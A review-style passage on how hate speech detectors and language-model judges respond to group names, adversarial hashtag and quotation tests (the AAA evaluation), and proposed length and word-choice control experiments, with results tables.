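Group names still affect how current language models judge hateful sentences. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates in which only the group name changes, across seven groups. On harmless sentences, the differences between groups largely disappeared. Earlier differences came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. But on hateful sentences, changing the name changed the verdict on 10.5% of templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

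Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Including HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. Every version of a template has the same true label, so the word "women" is clearly an irrelevant cue, and it could get a hateful sentence passed. This 2026 error is the reverse of one seen in 2017, when a group's name could get a harmless sentence flagged.

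### Tests built from a detector's own data

A fixed test such as HateCheck can't anticipate that one dataset will turn "football" into a sign of abuse. Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021), in *AAA*, short for Adversarial Attacks against Abuse, therefore built an evaluation that finds the suspicious words in each developer's own training data. It has four parts:

- Quoted abuse. A program puts an abusive post in quotation marks inside one of 317 templates taken from real tweets, none of which agrees with the quotation. The result is no longer abusive.
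- Abuse joined to an ordinary post. The program puts an abusive post in front of a harmless one, and the result is abusive.
- Harmless hashtags on an abusive post. A logistic regression picks the 100 words that count most strongly as evidence of ordinary speech. The program adds one to five of them as hashtags, and the post stays abusive.
- Suspicious hashtags on a harmless post. The program does the same with words that count as evidence of abuse, leaving out any that appear in a dictionary of hurtful words. The post stays harmless.

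The AAA score is the geometric mean of the percentages correct on the test's four parts. A coin toss scores 50, and a program that flags everything scores 0. Developers could cheat by making their detector ignore hashtags, so the tool also tests the detector on posts in which every word is a hashtag. If performance drops significantly, both hashtag parts score 0.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, in which a small edit changes the true label and the prediction should change too. Boundary removal and benign word insertion are invariance tests, so a detector that flags every text would pass both. The quotation part of AAA covers this gap because it is a sensitivity test, which such a detector fails.

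Calabrese and colleagues also checked an assumption that the 2018 experiment took for granted, that the added words don't change whether a post is abusive. Three annotators reviewed 100 abusive posts with harmless hashtags and unanimously agreed that every post was still abusive. They unanimously approved 87% of the harmless posts with suspicious hashtags.

The researchers tested a word-count model called an SVM, an ordinary BERT detector, and a BERT detector that others had trained to rely less on 25 group names. The table shows the percentage each one got right:

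| Training data and detector | Harmless, unaltered | Quoted abuse | Suspicious hashtags | Abusive, unaltered | Ordinary post added | Harmless hashtags | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism, SVM | 95.0 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 46.5 |
| Racism and sexism, BERT | 91.6 | 35.2 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Racism and sexism, debiased BERT | 82.2 | 19.6 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 45.5 |
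| Davidson, SVM | 88.7 | 9.7 | 51.8 | 92.4 | 79.1 | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| Davidson, BERT | 89.5 | 4.1 | 41.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 35.5 |
| Davidson, debiased BERT | 73.9 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 23.7 |

The 2018 experiment did not test the effect of adding a word or two to a text while keeping its spaces. Adding the harmless hashtags comes close to that test. It lowered BERT's detection rate by about 18 points on the racism and sexism tweets but by less than 2 points on the Davidson tweets.

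The detector that seemed robust in the second result wrongly flagged 96% of the quotations. About 83% of the Davidson tweets counted as abusive in this test, and Calabrese and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on them rely heavily on words from abusive posts. Neither a few harmless words nor a sentence condemning the quotation can outweigh such strong cues. A detector can therefore resist benign word insertion because it relies too much on word cues. This is another problem with the usual inference, under which such a detector would appear sound.

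The debiased BERT model did slightly better than ordinary BERT when the suspicious hashtags were only group names (56.9% against 50.0% on the racism and sexism data), but much worse with the full range of suspicious words. The researchers suggest that its training shifted its reliance from group names to other words. That is possible, but the model also flagged more posts of all six kinds in the table, including unaltered harmless ones, so a higher flagging rate overall could explain much of the difference.

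Calabrese, Ross and Lapata later used AAA to compare five copies of RoBERTa trained on the same posts with different random seeds, which set the starting point of training. Two copies had the same F1, 80.74, but their AAA scores were 47.2 and 35.7. One correctly labelled 62.9% of HateCheck's positive statements about groups as not hateful, and the other only 23.3%.

Chance in training can therefore affect which cues a detector uses, even when the data and design are the same. This weakens an argument in the 2018 paper, where Gröndahl and colleagues took the similar F1 scores of their four two-class designs as a sign that all four had learned something like simple word patterns. Detectors with equal scores can use quite different cues. A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In natural language inference, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern with an odds ratio of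 10 that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on.

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata also tried to change how a detector combines evidence. Their detector must find all the elements a policy requires, such as a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison, before it can label a post hateful. It scored 45.8 on AAA, against 31.2 for a BERT baseline, but this was still below chance, and its F1 was slightly lower than the baseline's. They also found that AAA's labels are sometimes wrong. Adding "#kill" to a harmless post that names a group can make the post hateful, and AAA then penalises a detector for labelling it hateful.

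### Controls that would separate the explanations

When adding the word "love" lowers a score, the cause could be the word's meaning, its lack of connection to the sentence, or the extra length. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic Wikipedia comments tended to be shorter and that their networks were sensitive to length, so even meaningless padding might make a comment look less toxic.

Three comparisons would help to separate these causes. One adds "love" to an intact hateful sentence, without deleting any spaces. Another adds a neutral word of the same length in the same place. The last puts "love" where it does change the meaning, for example by turning "I know you" into "I love you". The explanations predict different effects on the hate score:

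| Explanation | Neutral word added to "I hate you" | "Love" added to "I hate you" | "I know you" changed to "I love you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length lowers the score | Falls | Falls about as much | Little change |
| "Love" lowers the score wherever it appears | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| The detector considers what "love" applies to | Little change | Little change | Falls |

More than one explanation can be true of the same detector, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. The matching control for boundary removal is to join the words of harmless sentences too, as Wunderlin did.

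AAA contains a rough version of the length control, because it tests adding an ordinary tweet as well as adding one to five hashtags, and the tweet is usually longer. For BERT on the racism and sexism data, performance fell 7 points with the tweet and 18 with the hashtags. For the SVM on the Davidson data, it fell 13 and 38 points respectively. Word choice evidently mattered more than word count for these two detectors, though the comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary tweets weren't neutral and a hashtag differs from a plain word.

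Several recent studies include related controls. Ghorbanpour and Fraser isolated the effect of dilution by varying only the number of harmless sentences, but they didn't compare friendly additions with neutral ones.

*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) shows how much a control can change a conclusion. The toxicity of participants' messages seemed to fall with each experimental round. When the researchers replaced topic words such as "stupid" with neutral paraphrases, the estimated change per round went from −0.52 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale. The apparent fall occurred because participants stopped repeating an assigned claim that something "makes people stupid", not because they became less hostile.

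No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all three comparisons on a hate speech detector. Running them would take little work. Making one version of each of HateCheck's 140 plain statements of hatred with "love" added, and another with a neutral word added, would require only 280 new texts. The third comparison would also need a few dozen friendly sentences.
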